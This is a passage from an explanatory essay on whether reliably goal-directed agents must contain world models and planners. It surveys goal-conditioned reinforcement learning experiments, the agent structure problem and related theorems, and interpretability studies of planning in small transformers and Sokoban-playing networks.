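During learning, value spreads back from the goal one state per sweep, along the route backward chaining would take. Afterward, a system in state 2 only has to compare the neighboring states. A step right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a step left is worth 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561, so it goes right. It needs a world model only to know which state each step leads to. If it instead stores a value for each action in each state, it needs no world model to choose.

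The values in the table help to choose the actions, but it seems generous to call them a representation of the goal. They do contain some information about it. Anyone who saw the whole table could work out where the reward was, because the numbers rise toward state 5. Even a single value is informative, since a state should be worth 0.729 when the reward is four steps away. But nothing in the table identifies the outcome, and the numbers would be the same if the reward were food, money or an open door.

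### When the goal moves

Suppose someone moves the reward from state 5 to state 0 while the system is in state 2. A forward planner stores its target separately from its model of the corridor, so only the target has to change. The planner then searches again, finds "left, left", and moves to state 0. The cached-value system has no separate target to change, and its stored values still increase to the right, so it walks to state 5 and finds no reward, much as Adams's overtrained rats kept pressing for food they had come to dislike.

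It can relearn by repeating the sweeps with the new reward. All its values are correct after five sweeps, as many as it needed the first time. A system that updates only the states it visits may take much longer, because it keeps following its old values away from the new reward.

But a system can respond quickly to a moved goal without planning. Suppose it has stored a separate value for every combination of state and goal, which takes 36 numbers in this corridor. When someone changes its goal to state 0, it looks up the values for that goal and turns left immediately, still comparing only neighboring states. This is a simple goal-conditioned policy.

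Changing the corridor would reveal the difference. If someone built a passage from state 0 to state 5, a planner with an updated map would use it to get from state 1 to state 5 in two steps. The system with 36 numbers would keep going right, which takes four steps, until further learning corrected its values.

### Paying once or paying every time

Beren Millidge's distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* covers both kinds of system. Planners are direct optimizers. In a situation $x$, they look for the response $y$ that scores best on some measure $U$:

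$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y U(x, y)$$

Amortized optimizers do their main work earlier. Training adjusts the parameters $\phi$ of a function $f$ until its outputs are close to good responses $y_i$ on a large set of examples $x_i$, where $L$ measures the error:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i L\left(f_\phi(x_i), y_i\right)$$

After that, responding to a new situation takes only one use of $f$. The name refers to spreading a large initial effort over many later uses. Reinforcement learning starts without a set of correct responses, so the training procedure uses a substitute, such as the Bellman equation.

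The two kinds of optimizer tend to fail differently. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing time, while an amortized player has to learn from millions of games. But search works poorly when there are too many possible actions or their results are too uncertain. Amortized systems need little computation to respond, but they depend on how well their training carries over to new cases. Even in familiar cases, Marino, Piché and colleagues point out in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, a direct mapping from situations to actions can produce worse policies than optimizing the actions themselves.

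Many of the strongest systems combine the two. Millidge's examples include AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. A learned policy directs the search toward promising moves, and a learned value function estimates how good a position is, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game. People seem to do something similar, acting out of habit in familiar situations and planning when a task is new and important.

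These hybrids blur the boundary between cached values and forward search. The cached-value system in the corridor already searches forward, but only one step. One step is enough if the values are perfect, and looking further ahead can correct some of the errors if they are rough. So it is often better to ask how far ahead a system looks before it relies on something it learned than to ask whether it plans.

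### Learned steps and derived steps

An agent can likewise learn instrumental actions in advance or derive them when it needs them. The parent in Newell and Simon's example, who may never have dealt with a dead battery before, derives the next step by working out that it is to phone the repair shop. A parent who phones the shop out of habit whenever the car won't start has learned that step.

The two produce the same behavior while nothing changes. To tell them apart, an experimenter could leave the door unlocked and let the agent see that it is. An agent that derives its steps should skip the key if its world model includes the fact that unlocked doors open without one. An agent following the one-line corridor rule would still go to the key. The experimenter could also replace the key with a card that the agent has never used but can read about. Only an agent that derives its steps would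 then have a reason to fetch the card on the first attempt.

Some writers use "planning" for both. *P₂B*, an essay about why planning is useful, defines it as using a world model to predict the consequences of possible actions and taking the actions with good predicted consequences. The essay also counts a "bag of heuristics" that approximates this procedure as planning. One commenter objected that an optimal policy could be just a table, which has no planning to improve, and still pursue subgoals such as staying alive. Another replied that under the essay's definition, anything that acts like a planner is one.

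That definition makes it almost automatically true that reliable pursuit of distant goals involves planning, so it can't help determine what is inside the system. The essay does acknowledge that, in practice, replacing parts of the procedure with heuristics tends to narrow the range of environments in which a system behaves like a planner.

It also describes instrumental goals as a way of passing the buck. Someone who can't reach a goal right now can put their future self in a better position to reach it, for example by looking up from a phone to see where the door is. Cached values fit this description well. In the Bellman equation, a state with no reward of its own gets all its value from what the system can do next. A system can therefore be very good at getting into a better position without predicting anything beyond the next state.

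### Skills from a single distant goal

*Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning* trains goal-conditioned policies by trial and error. One advantage is that the system can learn from failures. An attempt to reach the door that ends in cell 4 teaches the system little about reaching the door, but it provides information about how to reach cell 4. Trainers usually supply goals ranging from easy to hard so that the system can build up to the hard ones.

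In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) trained agents without any easy goals. In three of the four tasks, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block to another bin or insert a peg into a hole. The fourth was a spiral maze. The agent received one observation of the finished state and tried to reach it in every attempt, with no rewards, demonstrations or subgoals. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task. The trained agents first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg.

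Long before those successes, the agents had learned to move the hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. These look like instrumental steps toward the goal. But the agents hadn't succeeded yet, so success can't have reinforced these steps, and no one had programmed the agents to derive them.

The method uses two learned lists of numbers. One, $\phi(s,a)$, describes a state and an action, and the other, $\psi(f)$, describes a possible future state. Training raises the product of the two when $f$ really did follow that action in some attempt, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. The product then approximates

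$$\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(f) = \log Q(s,a,f) - \log \rho(f),$$

where $Q$ is the discounted likelihood of reaching $f$ after taking the action and $\rho$ is how common $f$ is overall. For a fixed goal, the second term is the same for every action, so the policy learns to favor the actions most likely to lead there.

Liu and colleagues had expected this to work badly, because before the first success the system has no sound basis for judging what leads to the goal. Yet it outperformed both the same algorithm given easy, medium and hard goals designed by people and a standard method that received detailed rewards for progress. Agents from different training runs found different solutions. One pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it over, while another gently picked it up. When the researchers replaced the two lists with a single network that took in the state, action and goal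 together, the method stopped working, and they couldn't explain why.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. Under an assumption about how training aligns the two lists, the policy behaves as if it earned a reward for being in states whose $\psi$ resembles the goal's. At the start, nearly every state's $\psi$ does. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, training makes their $\psi$ less similar to the goal's, so unvisited states become more attractive. Once the agent reaches the goal, the $\psi$ of each state along the successful path becomes more similar to the goal's, and the agent can follow that path again.

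On this account, the arm learns to push the block partly because states with the block in a new place still look promising. That would also explain why Liu and colleagues saw apparent play, such as flipping the lid over or pushing the block far away, since these actions led to new states even though they didn't help achieve the goal.

To check whether the effect depended on neural networks, Bastankhah and colleagues built a version that stores its numbers in a table. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three locations and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The puzzle suits backward reasoning because the player must move the other disks out of the way before moving the largest. The agent used the true rules to see where each move led, but it looked only one move ahead and favored results that resembled the goal. It still learned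 to solve puzzles with three, four and five disks.

This is unusually clear evidence against the backward-reasoning claim, because the agent has no hidden network in which a planner might have formed, yet it represents its goal and reaches goals that require detours. However, the puzzles are small, with only 27 possible arrangements of three disks, and the agent needed many attempts to learn what a planner with the same rules could have worked out before its first move.

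Changing the goal representations had the effects this explanation predicts. In a maze of four rooms, the researchers gave the states in one patch of floor the same representation as the goal. The agent spent much more time in that patch and often detoured through it, even on attempts where it reached the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite representation, the agent avoided it and found another route.

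Later work has extended the approach. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) applies it to groups of agents that choose their own actions but share a goal, and *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) adapts it to on-policy training, in which a system learns only from its current policy's actions and their results. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang and Bortkiewicz (2025) deepened the networks from the usual 2 to 5 layers to as many as 1,024. Performance improved by a factor of 2 to 50, and the deeper networks learned different kinds of behavior. A network with that many layers has far more room for internal planning than a table does, but we can't tell from its success rate alone whether it does any.

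## Whether reliable success proves an internal planner

Bastankhah and colleagues knew that their table-based agent contained no planner because they had written it themselves. People who study a trained network often have little evidence besides its behavior, so a theorem about which kinds of success guarantee an internal planner would help them. Researchers have been looking for one since Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behavior implies an agent-like architecture, a question they call the *agent structure problem*.

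*Agent structure problem*, a summary by Dovetail, a research group working on the problem, calls the claim that reliable success implies agent structure a "pre-formal conjecture". The group would find either answer useful. If the claim is true, people could put a minimum on how agentic a system is just by watching it. If it is false, some systems could perform well across many environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects such systems to be less dangerous.

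### A table with every answer in it

A giant look-up table seems to show that reliable success does not prove an internal planner. The table has one row for every sequence of observations the system could receive, and each row gives the next action. Such a table could reproduce any planner's behavior, for as many steps as it covers, without planning. It would be absurdly large, since with 10 possible observations at each step, the sequences of length 20 alone would need $10^{20}$ rows. But if such a table is possible at all, planning is not strictly necessary.

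Garrabrant considered the lookup table and didn't accept it as a direct counterexample, because the right table is one among a vast number of wrong ones, and perhaps only an agent-like architecture could find it. Chess endgame tables are a small real example, since a program had to work backward from checkmate to fill them in. A program could print every possible table without searching, but someone would then have to pick out the right one. Garrabrant's fuller conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention.

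This makes the conjecture much harder to refute, but we can then learn little from it about what is inside the system. It holds for the one-line corridor rule, for example, because a person who understood keys and doors wrote the rule. For a trained network, it could hold even if all the planning took place during training. Garrabrant also doubted that anyone could define the terms so that the claim was true, useful and faithful to the original question. We could define agent-like behavior as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, but the claim would then be true by definition and therefore not useful.

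### A module that turns goals into plans

*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) discusses a version of the claim that concerns only a system's internal structure. In this version, a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of their possible states very likely contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the system gets larger or undergoes more optimization. The researcher Thomas Kwa had offered $5,000 to anyone who could state this precisely and prove it before Wentworth did.

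Wentworth uses "search process" to mean anything that takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of goals, and returns a plan that does well on it. It doesn't have to list possible actions and check each one. Forward search and backward chaining both qualify, so this version doesn't depend on the backward-reasoning claim. It does require that, apart from random noise, nothing pass between the search process and the rest of the system except goals going in and plans coming out. The world model must also be a separate part that takes in observations and answers the search process's queries, though Wentworth doesn't specify what those queries look like.

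Like a navigation app, a planner of this kind can find a route to any destination, but another part of the system has to supply the destination.

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth explained why training might produce such a module. Wentworth argued that training tends to favor compact solutions. If a solution needs only a few of a network's weights, the others can take almost any value without spoiling it, so the solution occupies a larger share of the possible settings and training is more likely to find it. Like Hubinger and colleagues with their very long maze, Wentworth expects a few general pieces to be more compact than a special piece for each problem.

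Wentworth adds a reason for the general piece to accept any goal. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle will look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. A search process that accepts any goal can call itself to solve these smaller problems, while one with Seattle built in would need separate machinery for them. Shortcuts also carry over from one goal to another. "Prefer roads that head toward the destination" works well on most road networks, and about equally well for every destination.

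This is a reasonable argument about what is likely, but it depends on the network facing a wide variety of problems. In the seven-cell corridor, the one-line rule is shorter than any search process, so compression favors the rule.

Wentworth set strict terms for a solution. Showing that a system behaves *as if* it had a model and a search process does not count. The mathematical setting has to be rich enough to represent the everyday world, which excludes any setting where the system can observe everything. A proof can use any one plausible formalization of the claim, but a disproof has to rule out all of them. That requirement seems fair for such an informal idea, but it also means that most counterexamples would not refute it.

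Commenters proposed several counterexamples. A virus can infect a whole population with a cough, and a program that exploits one security hole can take over computers around the world, yet neither has a world model. One commenter replied that these successes aren't robust, because people develop immunity or vaccines, engineers patch the hole, and the virus or program has no way to find another method. Natural selection is harder to dismiss because it keeps finding other methods. It is not at all clear which part of it would be the world model or the planner, and the same commenter admitted to being confused about this example.

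### Mixing the model into the plan

The researcher Alex Flint objected to the idea of separate parts. Flint imagined an agent that first forms a world model and then searches for a plan, and that does both by *gradient descent*, the standard method of improving a set of numbers through many small adjustments. A second agent could arrive at the same plan without ever settling on a world model:

1. Start with any plan.
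2. Draw a batch of possible world models and score each by how well it fits the observations.
3. Adjust the plan slightly to do better in each of those models, with larger adjustments for the models that scored higher.
4. Go back to step 2 and draw a new batch.

Suppose an agent doesn't know which end of a corridor has the key, and its observations fit "left" nine times as well as "right". Whenever it samples a map with the key on the left, it shifts its plan nine units toward going left. Whenever it samples a map with the key on the right, it shifts the plan one unit toward going right. After enough rounds it will go left, although it never recorded a conclusion about where the key is. Its memory would contain a plan, but no world model that summed up what it had learned.

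Another commenter doubted that this avoids modeling, because something still has to work out which models are good. That seems right. The second agent has information about its world and uses it to choose its actions, but it has no separate part where an investigator could find that information. So Flint's construction is an objection to the claim about modules, but not to the weaker claim that successful systems need information about how their world works. It also shows only that an equivalent agent without that separate part is always possible, not that one is likely.

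Flint acknowledged that the tangled agent would generally need more computation, and thought it would be interesting to prove that the most efficient version must keep modeling and planning separate. An example from the same discussion suggests why that might be true. A central computer sends out simple robots every day and makes more of whichever ones collected the most of some resource. This works without any obvious model or plan, but slowly. To speed it up, engineers could train a network on video from the robots to predict how well any new robot would do, and then search for designs predicted to do well. The faster system clearly has a world model and a planning process, and it has them because they save time. But the commenter who gave this example suspected that it was one of many ways to organize information for action, and nobody in the discussion offered a proof either way.

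### Filtering out everything that isn't an agent

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) sketches what a theorem might look like. It considers running every policy in some class in every environment in another class, then discarding the policies that perform badly, and then those with long descriptions. Altair hopes the remaining policies have agent-like structure, by which he means a world model, a planning module and a representation of what the system values.

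The limit on program length rules out the giant look-up tables, which need a row for every sequence of observations. Very short programs can't do much, so Altair sets the limit high enough to allow at least one real agent.

The environments also have to be varied. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy that followed the left wall would always reach the end. It would pass the tests for performance and length without being at all agent-like.

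Altair then asks for a lower bound on agent structure. Let $A(\pi)$ measure how agent-like the inside of a policy $\pi$ is, from 0 for a look-up table to 1 for an ideal agent. The theorem would supply a function $f$ such that

$$A(\pi) \ge f(p, \ell, t)$$

for every policy with performance of at least $p$ and a description no longer than $\ell$, after running for $t$ steps. Someone who knew how large a network was, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate how much agent structure it must have. A function that always equals 0 would satisfy this trivially, so the theorem would be worth having only if $f$ rose toward 1 as the tests became harder. Altair allows that this might fail, because there could be compact policies with perfect performance and no agent structure whatever.

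Altair hadn't defined most of these quantities, including $A$, and wrote that the sketch was not even a conjecture yet. Nobody has since proved a theorem of this kind, in either Altair's version or Wentworth's. Researchers have proved some much weaker results, a few of which concern what is inside a system.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) gives an exact lower limit on a table's length. A table that stores $N$ inputs and outputs in total, all different, takes up at least $N \log_2 N$ bits, even with the best possible compression. If a 10,000-bit program correctly answers 502 different inputs, a table for the same job would hold 1,004 entries and take up at least 10,011 bits. The program therefore can't be a table and must be using some regularity in the answers.

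The post calls this a "very weak" theorem, and commenters pointed out that most real programs are part table and part calculation. Ruling out a table also leaves a great many other possibilities, including the one-line corridor rule and the policy of keeping to the left wall.

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from Dovetail's fellowship program, gets a little further. It treats a policy as a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the goal and the history so far one symbol at a time, then outputs an action. The world grows in stages, each adding new starting points and goals. Any lookup table eventually meets cases it doesn't list and must use a default action, so in the long run its performance grows no faster than that of a policy that always takes the same action.

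A policy whose performance grows faster than that must therefore use at least two different actions, each in response to infinitely many inputs. A machine with a fixed number of states can do this only by revisiting states, so it must contain at least two separate loops. So success alone does prove something about the machine's internal structure. But the corridor rule can also have two loops, one for waiting in a "no key" state and one for waiting in a "has key" state. The post acknowledges that loops fall far short of what an agent would need.

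### How much a successful system must know

Other theorems concern how much information a successful system must have about its world, rather than how the system is structured. The best-known early attempt is the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970). In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth explains that they proved only that a regulator that works perfectly and without unnecessary randomness is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the state of the system and then acts on it. The regulator need not reconstruct anything itself, although people often quote the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Wentworth's repaired version shows that an information bottleneck, which limits how much the regulator can pass on from its observations to its later choices, can force it to build a model.

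The *internal model principle*, from 1970s control theory, does concern a controller's internal structure. It applies to controllers that keep a system exactly on target despite a lasting disturbance of a known kind. Under certain conditions, such a controller must contain a part that reproduces the process behind the disturbance. For instance, to hold a car at exactly 100 kilometers an hour on any steady slope, a cruise control needs a part that adds up past errors and keeps the total once the error is gone. This part is a very simple copy of the constant disturbance from the slope.

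Researchers working on agent structure returned to the principle in three posts in April and May 2025, the last of which proposed improvements. In its current form, the principle gives little support to the planner view, because the cruise control's internal model reproduces the slope's steady pull, while a planner needs to predict the result of each action it could take.

Touchette and Lloyd proved a more general result in 2004, which researchers on the agent structure problem revisited in late 2025. It uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Let $X$ be the state of the environment at the start and $A$ the controller's action. Then

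$$\Delta H \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A),$$

where $\Delta H$ is how far the controller reduces the entropy of the environment in one step, $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the largest reduction possible for a controller that can't observe $X$, and $I(X;A)$ is how many bits of information the action carries about $X$. A controller that beats every blind controller by three bits must therefore choose actions that carry at least three bits of information about the state.

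Earplugs reduce noise without detecting it. Noise-canceling headphones can do better because they pick up the incoming sound and produce its inverse. Their output therefore contains a great deal of information about that sound, but the information comes from a microphone. The theorem requires a successful controller to respond to the present state of its world, as a thermostat does.

Lower entropy is also a poor measure of success. Someone whose goal is to go out dressed for the weather could make the day perfectly predictable by always staying at home, without achieving that goal. A 2026 extension from Dovetail's fellowship replaces entropy with the distance between actual outcomes and a chosen goal. This avoids the problem but still concerns information rather than planning.

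Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider rewards that add up over many steps. They take a single fixed reward function and a policy that is optimal for it, and they assume that all environments with $n$ states and $m$ actions are equally likely beforehand. Learning which policy is optimal then provides exactly

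$$n \log_2 m$$

bits of information about the environment.

The proof is mostly counting. With $m$ actions and $n$ states, there are $m^n$ ways to assign one action to each state. By swapping the effects of two actions, Harwood and colleagues can turn any environment where one assignment is best into one where another is. Each assignment is best in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is best narrows the possibilities to $1/m^n$ of those environments. This holds for any reward function that doesn't give every state the same reward, whether rewards are discounted, averaged over time or summed over a fixed number of steps.

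For a world the size of Suau's corridor, with 14 states and 2 actions, the formula gives 14 bits, or one yes-or-no answer per state. A complete world model must specify 364 independent probabilities, because each of the 28 combinations of state and action could lead to any of the 14 states. A policy for one goal can't contain that much information, because it is only a list of 14 choices.

An agent that pursues one goal perfectly must have some information about its world, but that information may be much less than a world model. Harwood and colleagues add that their result does not show what form this information takes inside the agent. They assume that the policy is deterministic, has no memory and is exactly optimal, and they leave policies that are good but not optimal to later work.

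### A world model recovered from choices

Much more follows if the same agent can succeed at many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out how its world behaves. Their Theorem 1 rests on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and faces the same probabilities at all times.
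- The agent is a goal-conditioned policy with no randomness in its choices.
- Its goals are sequences of subgoals, each to be met now, at the next step or eventually, and a goal can also offer a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal, $n$, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.
- For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. The number $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate.

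Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let $\hat{P}$ be the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. For any depth greater than 1,

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

| True probability $P$ | Goal depth $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.071 |
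| 0.5 | 10,001 | 0 | 0.0071 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.071 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0 | 0.0045 |

The third row shows that an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate still reveals a fairly accurate model if its goals are deep enough. The error of 0.0045 in the last row is small in absolute terms but more than four times the true probability, so even a perfect agent may know very little about rare events if its goals aren't very deep.

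The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two options. Suppose one cell of a corridor is slippery, so that a step to the right from there works only 70 percent of the time. An experimenter tells the agent to move either left or right first, and then to try the slippery step 100 times. The agent meets the goal if it started left and the step works at most $r$ times, or if it started right and the step works *more* than $r$ times.

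The agent can't influence how often the step works. It can only pick the likelier option, and its first move shows which one it picked. If $r$ is 50, a perfect agent moves right, since more than 50 successes are very likely. If $r$ is 90, it moves left. It switches when $r$ reaches 70, which tells the experimenter that the step works about 70 percent of the time. A less reliable agent might switch somewhat early or late, which makes the estimate rougher. The experimenter can build a complete world model by repeating the procedure for every action in every state.

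The procedure doesn't work if the agent has to meet each goal in the next step. Such an agent only needs to know which action gives it the best chance. The same action can be best whether that chance is one in ten or nine in ten, so the choice doesn't reveal the probability. For their Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all goals of this kind whatever the probability is, so no method could learn anything about it from the agent's choices.

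Theorem 1 depends on when the agent has to reach the goal, not on how far ahead the agent looks. It therefore applies even to an agent that relies on cached values, provided that agent succeeds at enough multi-step goals.

Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents given more experience could handle deeper goals, but every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover any of the agents. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents handled deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict. This suggests the result doesn't depend on near-perfect competence, at least in a world this small.

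### Agents that guess and agents that can't see

Two of the assumptions are unrealistic for most AI systems, which often choose at random among good actions and rarely observe their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If the agent can act at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, but no model could be recovered from its choices. Below that limit, the recovered model's error still shrinks toward zero as the number of trials grows, but more slowly for agents that fail more. With $P = 0.5$ and 100 trials, the largest possible error is about 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.12 for one with a failure rate of 0.4. Cifuentes counts a goal with 100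 trials as having a depth of 201, because each trial has two steps, reaching the right spot and then getting the right result, and the opening move adds one more.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler choices are enough. Each original goal allows a huge number of alternative sequences, because successes and failures can come in any order. In a simpler goal, the agent might only have to choose between getting one success and getting two failures in a row. A perfect agent prefers the single success only if $P$ is above about 0.38, so its choice rules out some of the possible values of $P$. With longer runs of successes and failures, the experimenter can narrow the range as far as necessary.

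Cifuentes acknowledges that the result for agents that can't see everything is rather strange. It holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the slippery cell and step right, and it will repeat this until it has tried the step 100 times. It only has to choose its first move intelligently, and it may achieve the goal without knowing it.

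The result depends on the experimenter stating the goals in terms of the real, hidden states, so that an agent has to know about those states to choose well. If the goals were about what the agent could observe, a perfect agent in a world that always looked the same wouldn't need to know any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking a long time might also invalidate the result, because random wandering would no longer be good enough.

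### From a recoverable model to a planner

These theorems support one part of the planner view quite strongly. An agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have detailed information about what its actions lead to, however it was built. Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent cannot be trained "model-free", meaning without learning how the world works. Their result is more convincing on this point than the good regulator theorem, under which, as they note, a policy that takes the same action in every state would count as a model of its world.

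But the information doesn't have to be used for planning, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Cifuentes's wandering agent illustrates this. In a world with 14 states and 2 actions, there are 392 possible transitions from a state, by an action, to a next state. For 100 trials, the experimenter has 100 useful values of $r$ to ask about for each transition. A table with about 40,000 rows could list the best first move for each question, and the agent could look up its first move there and then move at random. It would do as well on all these goals as any agent could. An experimenter could recover a complete world model from its choices, even though it would never plan anything.

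The table in this example isn't large by the standards of ordinary software. The proofs only require an agent to succeed at these peculiar goals about counting successes, so it can meet that requirement without being good at much else. Harwood and colleagues call the goals unnatural, and *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* lists finding a more plausible set as an open problem. An agent that could also cross the city, win at chess and run a laboratory would need a far larger table, so it is much harder to believe that such an agent uses one.

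Recovering a world model from an agent's choices is a kind of decoding, one of the four tests for goal representations. To find out whether the agent plans with that model, an investigator would have to change the information inside the agent and see whether its choices changed to match.

The theorems also can't show that an agent has a goal of its own. The experimenter supplies every goal, and an agent that did nothing between requests would satisfy Theorem 1 equally well. Neither Richens and colleagues nor Cifuentes gives a reason to worry that a system will pursue an outcome nobody asked for.

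The result by Harwood and colleagues, with its single choice per state, is the relevant one for an agent that pursues only one goal. A key-fetching agent that never fails might encode nothing about its corridor except which way to go from each cell.

Garrabrant's point about causal history applies to the table, since whoever filled in the 40,000 rows had to use the probabilities to work out which option was likelier. The training process could have done the same work for a trained network, leaving the network with only the answers. Wentworth's compression argument addresses whether this would happen in a network too small to store all the answers, but nobody has turned that argument into a theorem.

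## Planning mechanisms found inside small trained networks

Researchers can sometimes tell whether an agent plans by examining its internal activations, though no theorem so far lets an observer tell from the agent's success alone. They decode a possible plan from a network's activations and then make a *causal intervention*, changing those activations to see whether the behavior changes as predicted. The networks they have studied this way are small by current standards and each performs only one task, but researchers can now describe in some detail how a few of them form plans.

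### Climbing a tree from the goal

The first clear case was a network that finds paths through trees. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained it on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes. For each tree, the network received a shuffled list of connections (such as "7 leads to 2"), a root and a goal, and had to output the path from the root to the goal one node at a time. It got the whole path right for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers.

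The network is a *transformer*, the type of network behind modern language models. A transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each item in its input and updates them in a series of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information between the items' positions. This transformer has 1.2 million weights and six layers, each with one attention head. It can't write down intermediate work, so it must work out each node of the path in a single run through the layers.

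Nobody programmed the network to trace the path back from the goal, which is the easy way through a tree, but it learned to. Suppose the path is 7, 2, 4, 9, where 7 is the root and 9 is the goal. The network finds the first step like this:

1. The first layer attaches each node's parent to it, so that the position for 9 also holds 4. It also copies the goal, 9, to the last position, where the network will produce its answer.
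2. The head in the second layer looks for the connection that ends in 9 and copies that connection's other end, 4, to the last position.
3. The head in the third layer does the same for 4, and adds 2.
4. The head in the fourth layer does the same for 2, and arrives at 7, where the path begins. The next step is therefore 2.

The network outputs 2 and then climbs from the goal again to determine the next output. The first layer only does the preparation, so the other five layers can climb at most five edges.

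Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by swapping activations between trees, which can show what a head's output represents, as damaging the head cannot. If the head in the third layer contributes only the node two edges above the goal, its output from any other tree with the same node in that position should work equally well. They made such swaps for every head, and the network kept close to 100 percent of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

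For longer paths, the network makes several climbs in parallel. The extra climbs start from other nodes, and the network stores their results at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as those of commas. If the climb from the goal has found a path from B through C to the goal, and another climb has found a path from A through E to B, the network can join the two at B. Replacing the contents of these spare positions with contents from other trees made almost no difference on paths of up to five edges but a large difference on longer ones.

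If that isn't enough, the last two layers apply a heuristic that favors children of the current node that have children of their own, because a node without any is a dead end unless it is the goal. The heuristic works best on long paths, since a 16-node tree with one long path has few side branches.

This is about as direct as evidence for backward reasoning gets. The experiment also supports the representation claim, but only in an undemanding form, because the goal is in the input and the network just has to copy it to where it is needed. The unity claim gets no support, since each head takes one small step and the plan comes from the order of the layers. And the task favors working backward so heavily that the result can't tell us what other distant goals require. (Brinkmann and colleagues also restricted their detailed analysis to lists that began with the lowest connections, although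 a first look at other orders suggested similar mechanisms.)

The number of layers limits how far a network can climb from the goal toward the root only because it has to finish the climb before answering. Yang and colleagues proved that a single-layer transformer can be trained to solve this kind of task if it can write out its working. It first writes the path from the goal to the root, which makes the backward reasoning readable in the output, and then writes the same path in reverse. One attention head finds the next node, while another tracks which stage the network has reached.

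### Boxes and targets

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a worker on a walled grid has to push four boxes onto four targets. The worker cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level impossible to solve.

In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network design that plays Sokoban well without a built-in planner or world model. It learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with points for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and a small penalty for each step. The network is *recurrent*, meaning it carries activations over from one move to the next. These activations are laid out like the board. Each of the three layers has 32 *channels*, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move.

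DRC networks solve more levels when they get extra time before the first move, as we would expect of a planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a network plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

Bush and colleagues first trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the worker will next step onto it, and the direction in which the worker will next push a box off it. Both depend on what the network will do, so nobody could simply read them off the board. Probes given only one layer's 32 activations for a single square did far better than probes given the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

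The routes grew from both ends over the first few moves of a level. In some examples, a route that turned out to be blocked was replaced by a longer one. When the researchers made the worker stand still for five steps, the decoded plan kept getting better at predicting the worker's later actions. But the evidence about the direction of the search came from looking at examples, and the researchers described it as qualitative.

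Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the mechanism for this search in the weights of another DRC network. Individual channels hold the plan, so they could read it without probes. In a channel for "box moves right", for example, a high number on a square means that the worker will push a box on that square to the right.

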